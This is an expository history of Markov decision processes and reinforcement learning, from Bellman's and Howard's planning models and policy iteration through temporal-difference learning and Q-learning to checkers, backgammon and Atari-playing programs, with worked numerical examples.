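Bellman later wrote that using the calculus of variations in control theory requires assuming that the planner has cause and effect under control and knows both the objective and the duration of the process. The planner must also know what to observe and be able to measure the state as accurately as necessary. He admitted that "in the real world, none of these assumptions are uniformly valid". He was more pessimistic about problems involving whole societies, where he thought nobody knows what a decision will lead to or can state the objectives with any precision.

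The gold-mining problem meets all these conditions because Bellman wrote them into it. The owner knows the four probabilities and shares, wants only gold, stops when the machine breaks, and can see exactly how much is left in each mine. The planner of a bombing campaign could not rely on any of these conditions. Only two atomic bombs had been used in war, so RAND had to estimate the chances of success from calculations and simulated raids. The planner would also have had to estimate the damage left by each raid, and the objective did not account for the crews.

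Bellman intended to start with the case where the planner knows everything and relax the assumptions one at a time. He first replaced the certain outcome of each decision with a set of possible outcomes whose probabilities were known, and the planner maximized the average result. The workshop example is a model of this kind, and the workshop's owner must still supply the objective, the horizon and a complete description of the state.

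## How did Markov decision processes become a planning tool?

Bellman had a general principle, but he still wrote a new equation for each problem. Between 1953 and 1962, he and others settled on a standard model and procedures for solving any problem that fits it. Part of this work came from game theory. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, studied contests in which two players move at the same time and one wins what the other loses. Their moves together determine the payment and the probability of each possible next state.

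### A game with one player

Shapley's games eventually end, because play has some chance of stopping at every step. A 10% chance of stopping reduces expected later payments exactly as a discount factor of 0.9 does. Solving such a game starts with a guess at what each state is worth to the first player. Each state then gets a table with a row for each of the first player's moves and a column for each of the second's. Each entry is the payment plus the expected value of the next state. The new guess for each state is what the first player can expect from its table if both play well.

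If the second player has only one move, the table has a single column and the first player takes the largest entry. The procedure is then value iteration. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, which extends Shapley's work to play that never ends, calls this case a game against a "dummy" and identifies it with an MDP.

Neyman's *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* explains why value iteration works from any starting guess. Suppose two guesses differ by at most 10 in any state and γ is 0.9. After one sweep, their figures for any given action differ by at most 9, because the reward is the same in both and the discount multiplies the difference in future value by 0.9. The figures for the best action therefore also differ by at most 9. Further sweeps bring the two guesses as close together as we like, so the equation has only one solution and every guess leads to it. A sweep may remove only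 a tenth of the error, which is why the workshop's values took so long to settle.

### A machine with many parts

Bellman (1957) named the single-player model in *A Markovian Decision Process*. His motivating case was a machine that makes items one at a time and has several parts that can fail. A failing part may spoil an item or stop the machine, and the chance of failure depends on how long the part has gone unchecked. Before each item, someone must choose to carry on, inspect a part, or replace it without inspection. The state records how many items the machine has made since each part was last checked. With three parts and counts from 0 to 99, there are a million states.

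Bellman wanted the policy that minimizes the "expected unit cost of production", without discounting. He began with the best result for a run of N items and then let N grow. His theorem, written here for rewards, is that the best total from state i is

f(i, N) ≈ Nr + x(i)

and the error never exceeds a fixed amount, however large N becomes. Here r is the average reward per step, which is the same from every starting state as long as the states form one "interlinked system". The number x(i) is a lasting advantage or disadvantage from having started in state i.

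The workshop behaves this way if its owner stops discounting. With five days left, the best total is 32.4 starting with a good machine and 22.3 starting with a worn one. With six days left, the totals are 37.3 and 27.4. Each extra day adds about 5, and starting with a good machine remains worth about 10 more than a worn one.

Bellman defined r as the highest average that any policy can achieve, but this definition does not show how to find it. His proof hints at a method by comparing the best policy's action with the alternatives in the equation for r. If an alternative did better, using it every time would raise the average above its maximum, which is impossible. When a policy is not yet the best, the same comparison shows how to improve it.

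### Fifty kinds of customer

Sears, Roebuck and Company, the American mail-order retailer, had to decide every season which customers should get a catalog. In a memoir first published in 1978, Howard recalled that he modeled this decision as an MDP when computers still used vacuum tubes. The model sorted customers into about 50 states. The reward was the profit from a customer's orders minus the cost of the catalogs. The transition probabilities came from special runs of the company's Addressograph system, which addressed mail from metal plates. Howard thought the study would have been impossible without that system.

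Value iteration produced a policy different from the one Sears had been using. The new policy took into account that a catalog could affect which state a customer would be in later, so it did not maximize the expected profit of the coming season. The model predicted an increase in profit of only a few percent, but for a company as large as Sears this was several million dollars a year. Sears tested the policy on a closely monitored sample of customers before adopting it for everyone, and Howard recalled that the results matched the predictions well. Outsiders cannot check this because the study was confidential. Howard supposed that the data were buried in the archives of Sears and the consulting firm Arthur D. Little.

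The computer runs took a long time, so Howard suspected there was a way to go directly to the best policy. He worked on this for about six months, during the period of his MIT thesis, *Studies in discrete dynamic programming* (Howard, 1958), and developed policy iteration. Bellman had already suggested improving a guessed policy. Howard said he had not known of this, but his supervisor, Kimball, might have. Howard couldn't write about Sears, so his 1960 book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* explained the method with invented examples.

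### The toymaker

The best known of these examples is a toymaker whose current toy is either a success or a failure. Advertising makes a successful toy less likely to go out of fashion. After a failure, research improves the chance of finding a successful toy.

| Current toy | Action | Expected profit this week | Chance of a successful toy next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | Do not advertise | 6 | 0.5 |
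| Successful | Advertise | 4 | 0.8 |
| Unsuccessful | Do no research | −3 | 0.4 |
| Unsuccessful | Do research | −5 | 0.7 |

Either activity costs 2 in the week when the toymaker pays for it. Begin with the policy that looks best week by week, which is to do neither. Howard called the long-run average reward the **gain**, written g. If v₁ and v₂ are the relative values of having a successful and an unsuccessful toy, then

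g + v₁ = 6 + 0.5v₁ + 0.5v₂

g + v₂ = −3 + 0.4v₁ + 0.6v₂

The two equations have three unknowns, but only the difference between v₁ and v₂ matters, so v₂ can be set to 0. This gives g = 1 and v₁ = 10. The toymaker earns 1 a week on average, and would gain by paying up to 10 to exchange a failure for a success.

The second step tests every action by adding this week's profit to the expected relative value of next week's toy:

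- With a successful toy, not advertising scores 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 11, and advertising scores 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 12.
- With an unsuccessful toy, doing no research scores −3 + 0.4 × 10 = 1, and research scores −5 + 0.7 × 10 = 2.

So the toymaker should do both. Solving the equations for this new policy gives g = 2, which is double the previous average profit, and v₁ is still 10. Because the relative values are unchanged, a second round of tests would give the same scores, and the procedure stops.

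There are only four policies here, so one could work out the gain of each. The Sears problem, with about 50 states, would have about 10¹⁵ policies even with only two choices per state. Each round of policy iteration requires only solving about 50 equations and making one comparison per state.

The method works the same way with discounting. An MIT course exercise about a manufacturer uses these figures. At γ = 0.9, the first policy is worth 15.49 with a successful toy and 5.60 with an unsuccessful one. After one round of improvement, the values are 22.20 and 12.31, and no further change helps. The exercise's solution calls the first policy "shortsighted" and the second "farsighted". The farsighted policy is better whenever γ is above about 0.69.

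### Why a round cannot make the policy worse

Howard (1964), in *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures*, proves this by comparing an old policy A with the policy B that replaces it. Call the amount by which B's action outscores A's in a given state the improvement there. It is never negative, because the rule keeps the old action unless another scores strictly higher. Subtracting A's equations from B's gives, for each state,

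increase in g + increase in v = improvement + expected increase in v at the next state

This has the same form as the toymaker's equations, with the improvement in place of the profit, so the solution has the same form too. The gain is the long-run average of the profits, and the increase in the gain is therefore the long-run average of the improvements under policy B. Because the improvements are never negative, the gain cannot fall. In the toymaker's case the improvement was 1 in both states, so the gain had to rise by exactly 1.

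The same equation rules out stopping too early. If no action scores higher than A's in any state, switching to any other policy would bring improvements of zero or less, so the gain could not rise.

### Policies that depend on the past

Howard's proof compares only policies that fix one action for each state "for all time". A toymaker might instead advertise only every third week, or do research after two failures in a row. Blackwell showed that such strategies can't do better than the best fixed policy in the discounted case. In Neyman's version of the proof, the optimality equation implies that, whatever has happened before, today's reward plus the discounted value of tomorrow's state is on average no more than the value of today's state. Adding this up over all days, with discounting, shows that no strategy can collect more on average than the value of its starting state. The fixed policy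 that solves the equation collects exactly that much on average.

Blackwell found the problem "substantially more difficult" without discounting. Total rewards grow without limit, and even the average reward may never settle. In an example of Neyman's, a player can take either 1 or 0 at each step. If the player takes 1 for a long stretch, then 0 for a far longer one, then 1 for one longer still, and so on, the average to date keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1. Blackwell approached the undiscounted problem by using discount factors closer and closer to 1. He proved that a single policy is best for all discount factors close enough to 1, just as the farsighted policy is best for those above 0.69.

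Neyman also proves that, over any number of steps, the total from such a policy is within a fixed amount of the best total. For example, a workshop owner who keeps repairing worn machines until closing day wastes some money on the last repairs, but the loss is never more than 9, whether the workshop has one day left or a thousand.

### The same answer from linear programming

Planners who already had software for Dantzig's linear programming could use it on an MDP. For the toymaker at γ = 0.9, MIT looks for the smallest V₁ + V₂ that satisfies four inequalities, one for each action:

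V₁ ≥ 6 + 0.9(0.5V₁ + 0.5V₂)

V₁ ≥ 4 + 0.9(0.8V₁ + 0.2V₂)

V₂ ≥ −3 + 0.9(0.4V₁ + 0.6V₂)

V₂ ≥ −5 + 0.9(0.7V₁ + 0.3V₂)

The smallest values that satisfy all four inequalities, 22.20 and 12.31, are the toymaker's best achievable returns, because any values that satisfy the inequalities are at least as high as the return from any policy.

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Howard showed that the unknowns in the dual of the undiscounted problem are shares of time. The toymaker chooses what share of weeks to spend in each state with each action. The shares must add up to 1, and successful toys must appear as often as they disappear. The best plan has a successful toy and advertising in 7/9 of weeks, and an unsuccessful toy and research in the other 2/9, which earns 4 × 7/9 − 5 × 2/9 = 2 a week. Howard recommended the dual because it usually has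 far fewer equations. The dual also makes it easy to add a limit, such as a cap on the share of weeks spent on research, because the limit is just one more constraint.

### Whose decision is it?

Howard's 1964 paper applies policy iteration to a machine that runs for a while, breaks down, and then needs a repair crew. With normal maintenance, the machine earns 6 per unit of time while it runs but lasts only 1/5 of a unit on average. With expensive maintenance, it earns 4 and lasts 1/2. The plant's own crew takes an average of 1/4 of a unit to repair it and costs 1 per unit of time, while an outside crew takes 1/7 and costs 1.5. Every restart costs another 0.5. Only the average times affect long-run profit, however irregular the breakdowns. Choosing the cheaper maintenance and crew yields an average profit of 1 per unit of time, and choosing the more expensive ones yields 2. Howard concludes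 that "the management of the machine facility should therefore find it most profitable" to use expensive maintenance and the outside crew.

That sentence is advice from an analyst to a client. The analyst listed the states and the options, took profit as the objective, and did the calculation. The management receives the money and decides whether to follow the recommendation. The rewards are the management's earnings, sorted by the state the machine was in, although Howard writes elsewhere in the paper that "the system will earn" them. Operations research textbooks kept this view. Hillier and Lieberman introduce MDPs as a way "to design the operation" of a random process.

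The 1960 book has one example in which the person making the choices is also in the model. As the University of Texas quotes it, a taxi driver works in three towns and can cruise for passengers, wait at a cab stand or, in two of the towns, wait for a radio call. The driver follows the policy and keeps the fares, but the analyst lists the options and assumes that the driver wants only fares. A driver who would rather finish near home needs a different set of rewards, and can tell the analyst before the calculation starts.

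The Sears model also represented people, but as states. A customer's decision to order appeared only as a transition probability, and the reward was Sears's profit, so whether customers liked getting the catalogs mattered only through its effect on what they bought. Neyman states the general principle that if all but one of the players in a game follow fixed rules, the remaining player faces an MDP. The other players are then part of that player's environment.

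Game theory had decision-makers inside its models from the start. Shapley's players choose moves and receive their own payments, but they do not learn by playing. Before the first move, the mathematician, who knows all the payments and probabilities, works out how a player should act.

### Why did so few firms use it?

In 1978 Howard knew of only one other significant application, to trading in metals futures, and that was also confidential. He felt "a sense of loss" that mathematicians had taken over the subject while so few organizations used it. He thought that people with suitable problems did not know the models well enough, while "the people who know the models seldom confront practical problems". He also blamed journals, because most editors were academics who he believed could not judge applied work, and firms, because they gave their analysts little reason to publish it.

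Getting data had been another obstacle, but by 2002 Howard thought it was gone. In a note added to the memoir, he wrote that a modern database could instantly produce the probabilities that had once taken so much work with Addressograph plates. Stores and websites now recorded what customers bought, so firms could apply MDPs routinely.

Sixteen years later, Rust (2018), in *Has dynamic programming improved decision making?*, contrasted the method's huge influence on economics, engineering and artificial intelligence with how rarely anybody still used it to make better decisions in business or private life. Cheap data had evidently not been enough to make its use common. Secrecy may explain some of the gap, since a survey of known applications would have missed Sears too, but Rust's explanations suggest that secrecy is not the only cause.

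Rust considers three explanations for why dynamic programming is rarely used in practice. People may have learned by trial and error to act almost as if they had solved the equations. They may be making poor decisions, unaware of dynamic programming or unable to set up the problem. Or real problems may be too large for anybody to solve. Rust finds little evidence for the first explanation and thinks the other two are more likely. Many decisions, such as choosing a career or running a whole company, are also too vague to write down as states and rewards.

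Chow and Tsitsiklis proved in 1989 that if both states and decisions can vary continuously, no algorithm can avoid Bellman's curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth in work as the number of variables increases, in the worst case. Rust proved in 1997 that with a finite list of choices, a method based on random sampling can find approximate solutions without that growth.

Firms have done better by splitting up their problems. In one case, Rust approximates a steel company's inventory problem with about 9,000 separate two-variable problems instead of one with 18,000 variables. This gives an exact solution to a simplified version of the company's business. He expected the fastest growth in pricing, where there was evidence that computer-recommended prices had raised revenues and profits. He described such recommendations as "suggestions that can be ignored", which leaves the decision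 to the manager.

More recent evidence on adoption is thin. Course slides from Duke University (2026) list fleet maintenance, road maintenance and the retransmission of data packets among the applications of MDPs, but the list doesn't show how many organizations follow the resulting policies. The slides cite Howard and Rust for fleet maintenance. In his study of bus engines, Rust assumed that the superintendent was already choosing well when to replace them, and used his decisions to infer the costs he had in mind, rather than to advise him on when to replace the engines.

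## How did the planner's model become a learning agent?

Howard needed Sears's records first, because policy iteration starts from a complete table of probabilities and rewards. A hungry animal has no such table, but its behavior still improves. Psychologists had studied that kind of learning since the 1890s, but for decades few people connected it with dynamic programming. Between about 1977 and 1989, a handful of researchers combined the two, and their work led to modern reinforcement learning.

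### Learning by trial and error

In 1911 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike stated his law of effect. When an animal responds to a situation in several ways, the responses that bring satisfaction become more likely the next time, and those that bring discomfort become less likely. In a 1948 report Alan Turing sketched a machine that would learn like this. Whenever it had no settled action, it would pick one at random and record the choice as tentative. A "pain" signal would cancel all the tentative entries, and a "pleasure" signal would make them permanent.

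Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, designed a tic-tac-toe player made of matchboxes in the early 1960s. Each box stood for a position in the game and held colored beads, one color for each possible move. A bead drawn at random decided the move. After the game, Michie added beads to the boxes used in play or took some away, depending on the result.

If a single blunder loses the game, the good moves before it lose beads too, and it takes many games to tell them from the blunder. In 1961, Marvin Minsky named this the credit-assignment problem, which is how to divide credit for a success among the many decisions that may have led to it. A planner with a complete table can solve it by calculation. In the workshop, a good machine is worth about 10.3 more than a worn one, so the value function credits a repair on the day it happens, even though the money comes in later.

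During the 1960s and 1970s, most researchers on learning machines turned to supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the right answer for each example. Trial and error is harder because the learner gets only a score for what it did and isn't told whether another action would have scored higher. In 1972 Harry Klopf objected that the field had lost sight of the drive to get something from the environment. He proposed that every neuron treats its excitatory inputs as rewards and its inhibitory inputs as punishments. Sutton and Barto say these ideas led them to reinforcement learning.

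In Thorndike's law and Klopf's theory, the satisfaction belongs to the learner. In the planners' models, the money belonged to a client.

### A learning device at RAND

Bellman also considered learning. In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes* (1959), he and Kalaba describe a "decision-making device" that starts with incomplete knowledge of a process and may "adapt itself to its environment" as information comes in.

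Their method adds the information the device has gathered to the state. Suppose the workshop's owner does not know the probability that a good machine wears out on a given day, and at first considers every value equally likely. After m days on which a good machine wore out and n on which it did not, the owner's estimate of that probability is (m + 1)/(m + n + 2). If a good machine wore out on three days out of four, the estimate is 4/6, or 0.67. The state is now the machine's condition together with m and n, and the Bellman equation applies as before. The gun test in the 1940s had worked the same way, with the probability of each possible hit rate as its state.

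This equation even accounts correctly for the value of information, since running a good machine leads to a state in which the owner knows more. But the number of possible states grows quickly. With one unknown probability and up to 100 days of running, there are 5,151 possible pairs of counts, and each further unknown multiplies that number. The analyst also has to work out beforehand what to do after every possible sequence of results, so the device follows the analyst's plan for learning.

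The device also receives no rewards. It observes the new state after each decision, but the function it is supposed to maximize appears only in the analyst's equation. Bellman and Kalaba did not assume that the analyst would know this function, since planners may not even know the "over-all purpose" of a process.

### A pole on a cart

Sutton and Barto think the two traditions stayed apart mainly because they belonged to different disciplines with different goals. Another reason they give is that backward induction starts on the last day and works back to the present, whereas an animal has to learn going forward.

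In 1977 the computer scientist Ian Witten published an adaptive controller for MDPs that learned forward in time. He built on STeLLA, a trial-and-error system by the New Zealand researcher John Andreae, and took the MDP and the discounted total reward from dynamic programming. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988), Sutton credits Witten as the first to correct predictions of such a total by comparing each prediction with the next. Also in 1977, Paul Werbos proposed "heuristic dynamic programming", which used similar corrections to approximate the results of dynamic programming. Neither proposal caught on immediately, and Sutton and Barto did not come across Witten's paper until 1981.

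By then they were finishing a system of their own. In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) took up a task that Michie had also studied, keeping a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart. The only feedback is a failure signal when the pole falls too far or the cart reaches the end of its track. The push that caused the failure may have come many steps earlier, so this is a credit-assignment problem.

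One part of their system chose the pushes. The other, the critic, used the failure signal to learn how promising each situation was, and could then score each push immediately by whether the situation had improved. The design came from Klopf's work and theories of animal learning, with little influence from dynamic programming. Barto, Sutton and Watkins made the connection to dynamic programming later, in their 1989 paper *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*. The critic evaluates the current policy and the other part improves it, much as in Howard's policy iteration, except that both happen at the same time.

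### Temporal-difference learning

In his 1988 paper, Sutton studied the critic's learning rule separately from any control task. His example is a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast rises from 50% on Monday to 75% on Tuesday, the forecaster can raise the prediction for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday. Sutton called this temporal-difference (TD) learning because it learns from the difference between successive predictions. The earliest known program to use it was Arthur Samuel's checkers player of 1959.

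When the prediction is a discounted total of rewards, the simplest TD rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces V(s), the current estimate for state s. The program has just received the reward r and arrived in state s′. The sum r + γV(s′), where γ is the discount factor, is a new estimate of the same total, made one step later, and it includes the reward just received. The bracketed term, called the TD error, is the gap between the new estimate and the old one. The step size α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gap that the update closes.

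Barto and colleagues derive the rule from the Bellman equation by replacing the expected reward with the reward actually received, and the average value over all possible next states with the value of the state actually reached. Under the repair policy, for example, a good machine has a value of 53.4. If it is still good the next morning, the new estimate is 10 + 0.9 × 53.4, or 58.1. If it has worn out, the estimate is 10 + 0.9 × 43.1, or 48.8. These estimates are off by about 4.7 in opposite directions, and each occurs half the time, so the errors cancel on average. The program doesn't have to be given the probability of one half, because the outcomes it learns from already occur at that rate.

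Sutton also relied on the Markov assumption. Suppose that a chess program has reached position B ten times and lost nine of those games. It then meets a new position, A, which leads to B, and this time it wins. Based on results alone, A has a perfect record. TD learning bases its estimate for A on the record of B, from which the program has now won 2 games out of 11, or 18%. Sutton proved that if a program trains repeatedly on the same set of games, with a separate entry for each position and a small enough step size, its TD estimates settle on the figures a planner would calculate by treating the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, such as the 18% here. That is the more sensible estimate as long as the chances of winning from B do not depend on how the game got there.

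### An animal inside the model

A critic can rate a good machine above a worn one, but a program can't use those ratings alone to choose an action unless it knows where each action leads. Christopher Watkins, then at Philips Research Laboratories in England, found a way around this. Watkins recalls in *Turing Award 2025* that he read the pole-balancing paper over and over on a flight home from California in 1987. It seemed to him "curiously unrelated to other theory", and he went to the company library to look for a theory explaining why it worked. There he found Bellman and Dreyfus's *Applied Dynamic Programming*, published 25 years earlier, and learned about MDPs from it.

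The book's methods required complete knowledge of the MDP. Watkins asked, "what if a small animal or agent were living inside an MDP?" It would see one state at a time, without knowing the probabilities. His thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), begins with behavioral ecology, in which biologists used dynamic programming to calculate the best policy for an animal. Watkins thought it implausible that animals do such calculations, and looked for ways they could learn the policy from experience.

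His simplest method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate for each action in each state. Q(s, a) is the discounted total to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterward. The update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

where "max" picks the highest current estimate among the actions b available in the next state s′. The other symbols mean the same as in the TD rule. That rule comes from the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, while Watkins's comes from the Bellman optimality equation.

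Suppose the workshop's machine is worn and the program repairs it. The estimate for repairing a worn machine is still 0, and the step size is 0.1. The program receives a reward of −5, and its best estimate for a good machine is 50. The fresh estimate is −5 + 0.9 × 50, or 40. The program moves the old estimate a tenth of the way from 0 to 40, which makes it 4. If the best estimate for a good machine stays at 50, a second repair raises the estimate for repairing to 7.6 and a third to 10.8. The true value is 43.1, which the estimate can approach only as the best estimate for a good machine approaches 53.4.

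The program received a negative reward, but its estimate for repairing went up because, as in dynamic programming, it counted the value of the next state along with the immediate reward. An animal that followed Thorndike's law and felt only the immediate penalty would have become less likely to repair.

### When does Q-learning work?

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded and the program keeps a separate table entry for every action in every state and never stops trying any of them. The step sizes for each entry must also shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition. With a constant step size of 0.1, which does not, each day's result would move the estimate for a good machine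 up or down by about 0.47 even if the estimate were exactly right. That is more than the 0.3 advantage of repairing a worn machine over running it.

The proof turns the program's experience into a card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and step size from one step. The newest card is on top, and the bottom card holds the starting guesses. A player in some state chooses an action and looks down through the deck for the first card with the same state and action. The player tosses a coin whose chance of heads equals the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below it. On tails, the player throws the card away and looks for the next match.

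For the repair above, the player has a 0.1 chance of getting 40 and a 0.9 chance of going down to the starting guess of 0, so the repair is worth 4 on average. The Q-learning update gives the same value. Watkins and Dayan show by backward induction from the bottom card that the program's estimates are therefore always the correct solution to the card game with the current deck. As the deck grows, the game gets closer to the real process. In 1992, Sutton called the proof a landmark.

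The requirement to keep trying everything is hard to meet in practice. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and the program always takes the action with the higher estimate. If it happens to run the machine on the first morning it is worn, the estimate for running rises to 0.4, while the estimate for repairing stays at 0. The program will then run the worn machine forever. The estimate for running climbs toward 40, the correct value of never repairing, but the program never repairs the machine, so it never learns that repairing is better.

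Starting with estimates that are too high would make the program try both actions, but Watkins says this leads to far too much exploring in a large problem. He calls reinforcement learning "half an algorithm", with the control of exploration as the other half.

### Did anything change except the words?

Some of the planners' successors think very little changed. *The communities of sequential decision problems*, a guide on the website of the operations researcher Warren Powell, describes early reinforcement learning as "a set of algorithmic techniques for approximating Bellman's equation". The control theorists Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis treated the same methods in their 1996 book *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* and kept the engineers' language of costs and controls. Sutton, Barto and Williams, among the founders of the field, made a similar claim in the title of a 1991 paper, *Reinforcement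 Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, where "direct" means the controller improves without first building a model of the system. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto count dynamic programming as part of reinforcement learning, though they admit that this feels "a little unnatural" for methods that need complete knowledge.

The new words arrived gradually. In Blackwell's 1962 paper, "we" receive an income. In 1989 Barto and colleagues still wrote of a "decision maker" who receives a "payoff", although the problem had already changed, because their decision maker had to act without the table of probabilities. Watkins and Dayan have an "agent" that moves around a world and receives a "reward". By 1996, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* called an agent connected to its environment the "standard" model.

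No longer assuming that the probabilities were known was a real change, but it did not require agents, since Bellman and Kalaba had already dealt with unknown probabilities in 1959. The new idea was that a program could work without estimating them at all. This was optional, because a program can also estimate the probabilities as it goes and plan with the estimates, as in Sutton's Dyna systems of 1990. Watkins and Dayan warn that treating such estimates as certain is harmful early on, when the program has seen little.

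Moving the decision-maker into the model did not change the equations. Watkins and Dayan describe their agent's world as a controlled Markov process "with the agent as a controller", a description any engineer of the 1960s would have understood. Someone outside the model still chooses the states, actions, discount factor and rewards. Rust distinguishes learning programs from the standard methods by their need for less human input, though they still need some.

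The reward is the strongest evidence of a real change. Howard's client earned the profit whether or not it was reported to the policy, but a Q-learning program has to receive the reward as a number to learn from it. Sutton and Barto's textbook defines the agent's goal by this signal, which passes "from the environment to the agent", and they hypothesize that any goal can be expressed this way. The idea that the learner itself receives the satisfaction is much closer to the work of Thorndike and Klopf than to anything done at RAND.

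The difference matters when the signal is wrong. Suppose that in June a fault in the workshop's billing system makes every repair appear to cost 8 instead of 5. An owner who worked out the policy in January will keep repairing worn machines, but a program still learning from the billing system will eventually stop, even though a repair still costs the owner 5.

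## What did learning programs achieve, from checkers to Go?

Researchers have used games since the 1950s to test whether machines can learn from experience, partly because computers can easily play millions of them. The rules of a board game also settle who has won, so the result rarely misleads a learning program, whereas a fault in a billing system can mislead a program that learns to run a workshop. Four of the best-known programs learned checkers, backgammon, Atari video games and Go.

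### Checkers without a reward

Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program for IBM's early computers and demonstrated a learning version on television in 1956. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) explains how it worked. The state was the board position. To choose a move, the program usually looked at least three moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. It then worked backwards, assuming it would choose the highest score on its turns and its opponent would choose the lowest. This is backward induction, except that it starts from estimated scores because the end of the game is too far away.

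The score was a weighted sum of 16 board features, which the program selected from a list of 38, plus a term for the number of pieces. After each turn, the program compared its score for the previous position with the score it got by looking ahead from the current one. If the old score was 4 and the new one was 10, the old score was probably too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had raised it and less to those that had lowered it.

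Temporal-difference (TD) learning works in the same way, but Sutton's rule includes the reward, which ties the estimates to something outside them. Samuel's rule had no reward, so a program could satisfy it with useless scores. If every position had the same score, successive scores would always agree and the program would have nothing to correct. Samuel saw this danger and gave the piece advantage a weight that learning could not change, which in effect set the program's goal. He wrote that if the sign of that term were reversed, the program would learn to play a better and better game of "give-away" checkers.

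The fixed term was an imperfect substitute for a reward. Having more pieces usually leads to a win but is not the same as winning, and the adjustable features could in principle cancel the term out. Learning sometimes went wrong. The program trained against a copy of itself with frozen weights, and after three losses it set its largest adjustable weight to zero, which Samuel called a "fairly drastic and arbitrary change".

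Samuel also tried storing positions with their scores, about 53,000 in all. This version of the program had trouble finishing games. With two kings against one, nearly every move leads to another winning position, so the scores did not distinguish the moves that made progress. Samuel solved this by shrinking a score slightly for each step of look-ahead, much as a discount factor would, so that a quick win scored higher than a slow one.

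People who played the version that adjusted its weights considered it "a better-than-average player" after 28 training games, though 28 games is a small test. Samuel was more confident that a program could learn, in 8 to 10 hours of computer time, to play better than its author. In a later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he reported a much stronger program that still could not outplay checkers masters.

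### Backgammon by self-play

Backgammon players roll dice and race their pieces around a board. There are 21 different rolls, with about 20 legal moves for each, so looking one turn ahead means considering several hundred positions. This makes deep search impractical, so a program needs to judge positions well without it.

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a program that learned to do this. It used a neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. The input was the number of pieces each side had at each point on the board, and the output was an estimate of how the game would end. Backgammon has far too many positions to list in a table. With a network, correcting the estimate for one position also changes the estimates for similar positions, so the program can judge positions it has never seen. However, Watkins and Dayan's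 proof for Q-learning does not apply to such a network, because the proof requires separate entries.

The only reward came at the end of the game and depended on who had won and whether the win counted double. Tesauro used TD(λ), a version of TD learning in which each error also corrects the estimates for earlier positions. The correction is multiplied by λ (lambda) for each step back. If λ is 0.5, the latest estimate gets the full correction, the one before it gets half, and the one before that a quarter.

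The network chose the moves for both sides. Its weights were random at first, and early games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. After 200,000 games, a network that started with no knowledge of strategy played about as well as Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon. Neurogammon had learned from recorded expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the network's input and tested the new version against some of the world's best players.

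| Version | Training games | Opponents | Test games | Net points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | Robertie, Magriel and Davis | 51 | −13 |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | Players at the 1992 World Cup | 38 | −7 |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Robertie | 40 | −1 |

These matches were too short to rank the program precisely, since a few lucky rolls could change the result by several points. Its effect on expert play is stronger evidence of its skill. For some opening rolls, experts had for 30 years moved a piece to an exposed point, hoping that the opponent would not hit it. TD-Gammon chose a different move. When it played out the positions after both moves thousands of times with different dice, its move did better. That test relied on TD-Gammon's play, but a few leading players then tried the move in tournaments and did well. By 1995 nearly everyone used it.

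Tesauro gave the dice much of the credit for the program's success. They exposed the program to a wide variety of positions and ensured that even random play eventually produced a winner. They also made the values smoother, because a small change in position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly. Without dice, a program that plays only itself might encounter a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that works against itself.

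He also explained how the program could choose good moves even though its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point, and good play depends on smaller differences than that. The moves available on one turn lead to similar positions, and the network makes similar errors about them. If two moves are really worth 0.30 and 0.27 and the network rates both 0.12 too high, it still picks the better one.

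TD-Gammon's approach did less well in chess, checkers and Go. According to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), this led to a widespread belief that TD-Gammon was a special case. Researchers had also shown that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, with its estimates growing without limit, and most researchers turned to simpler formulas with better guarantees.

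### Atari games from pixels

Mnih and colleagues, at the London company DeepMind, returned to neural networks with a program called the deep Q-network (DQN). It learned from the picture on the screen to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console popular in the 1980s. They first tested it on seven games, and then on 49 in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015).

A single screen is not a Markov state. In Pong, for example, it shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Mnih and colleagues therefore defined the state as the whole sequence of screens and actions, which makes the game an MDP, but they gave the network only the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 gray pixels. For each joystick action, the network estimated the discounted total of future rewards, with γ at 0.99. The rewards were based on changes in the game's score. The network learned by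 Q-learning with three additions.

The first was a replay memory, which stored the last million steps of play so that the program could learn from small random samples of them. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so learning from them in order is inefficient. It can also cause a feedback loop, in which a program that prefers moving left sees mostly the left side of the screen and learns little about the right. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance fell sharply without the replay memory.

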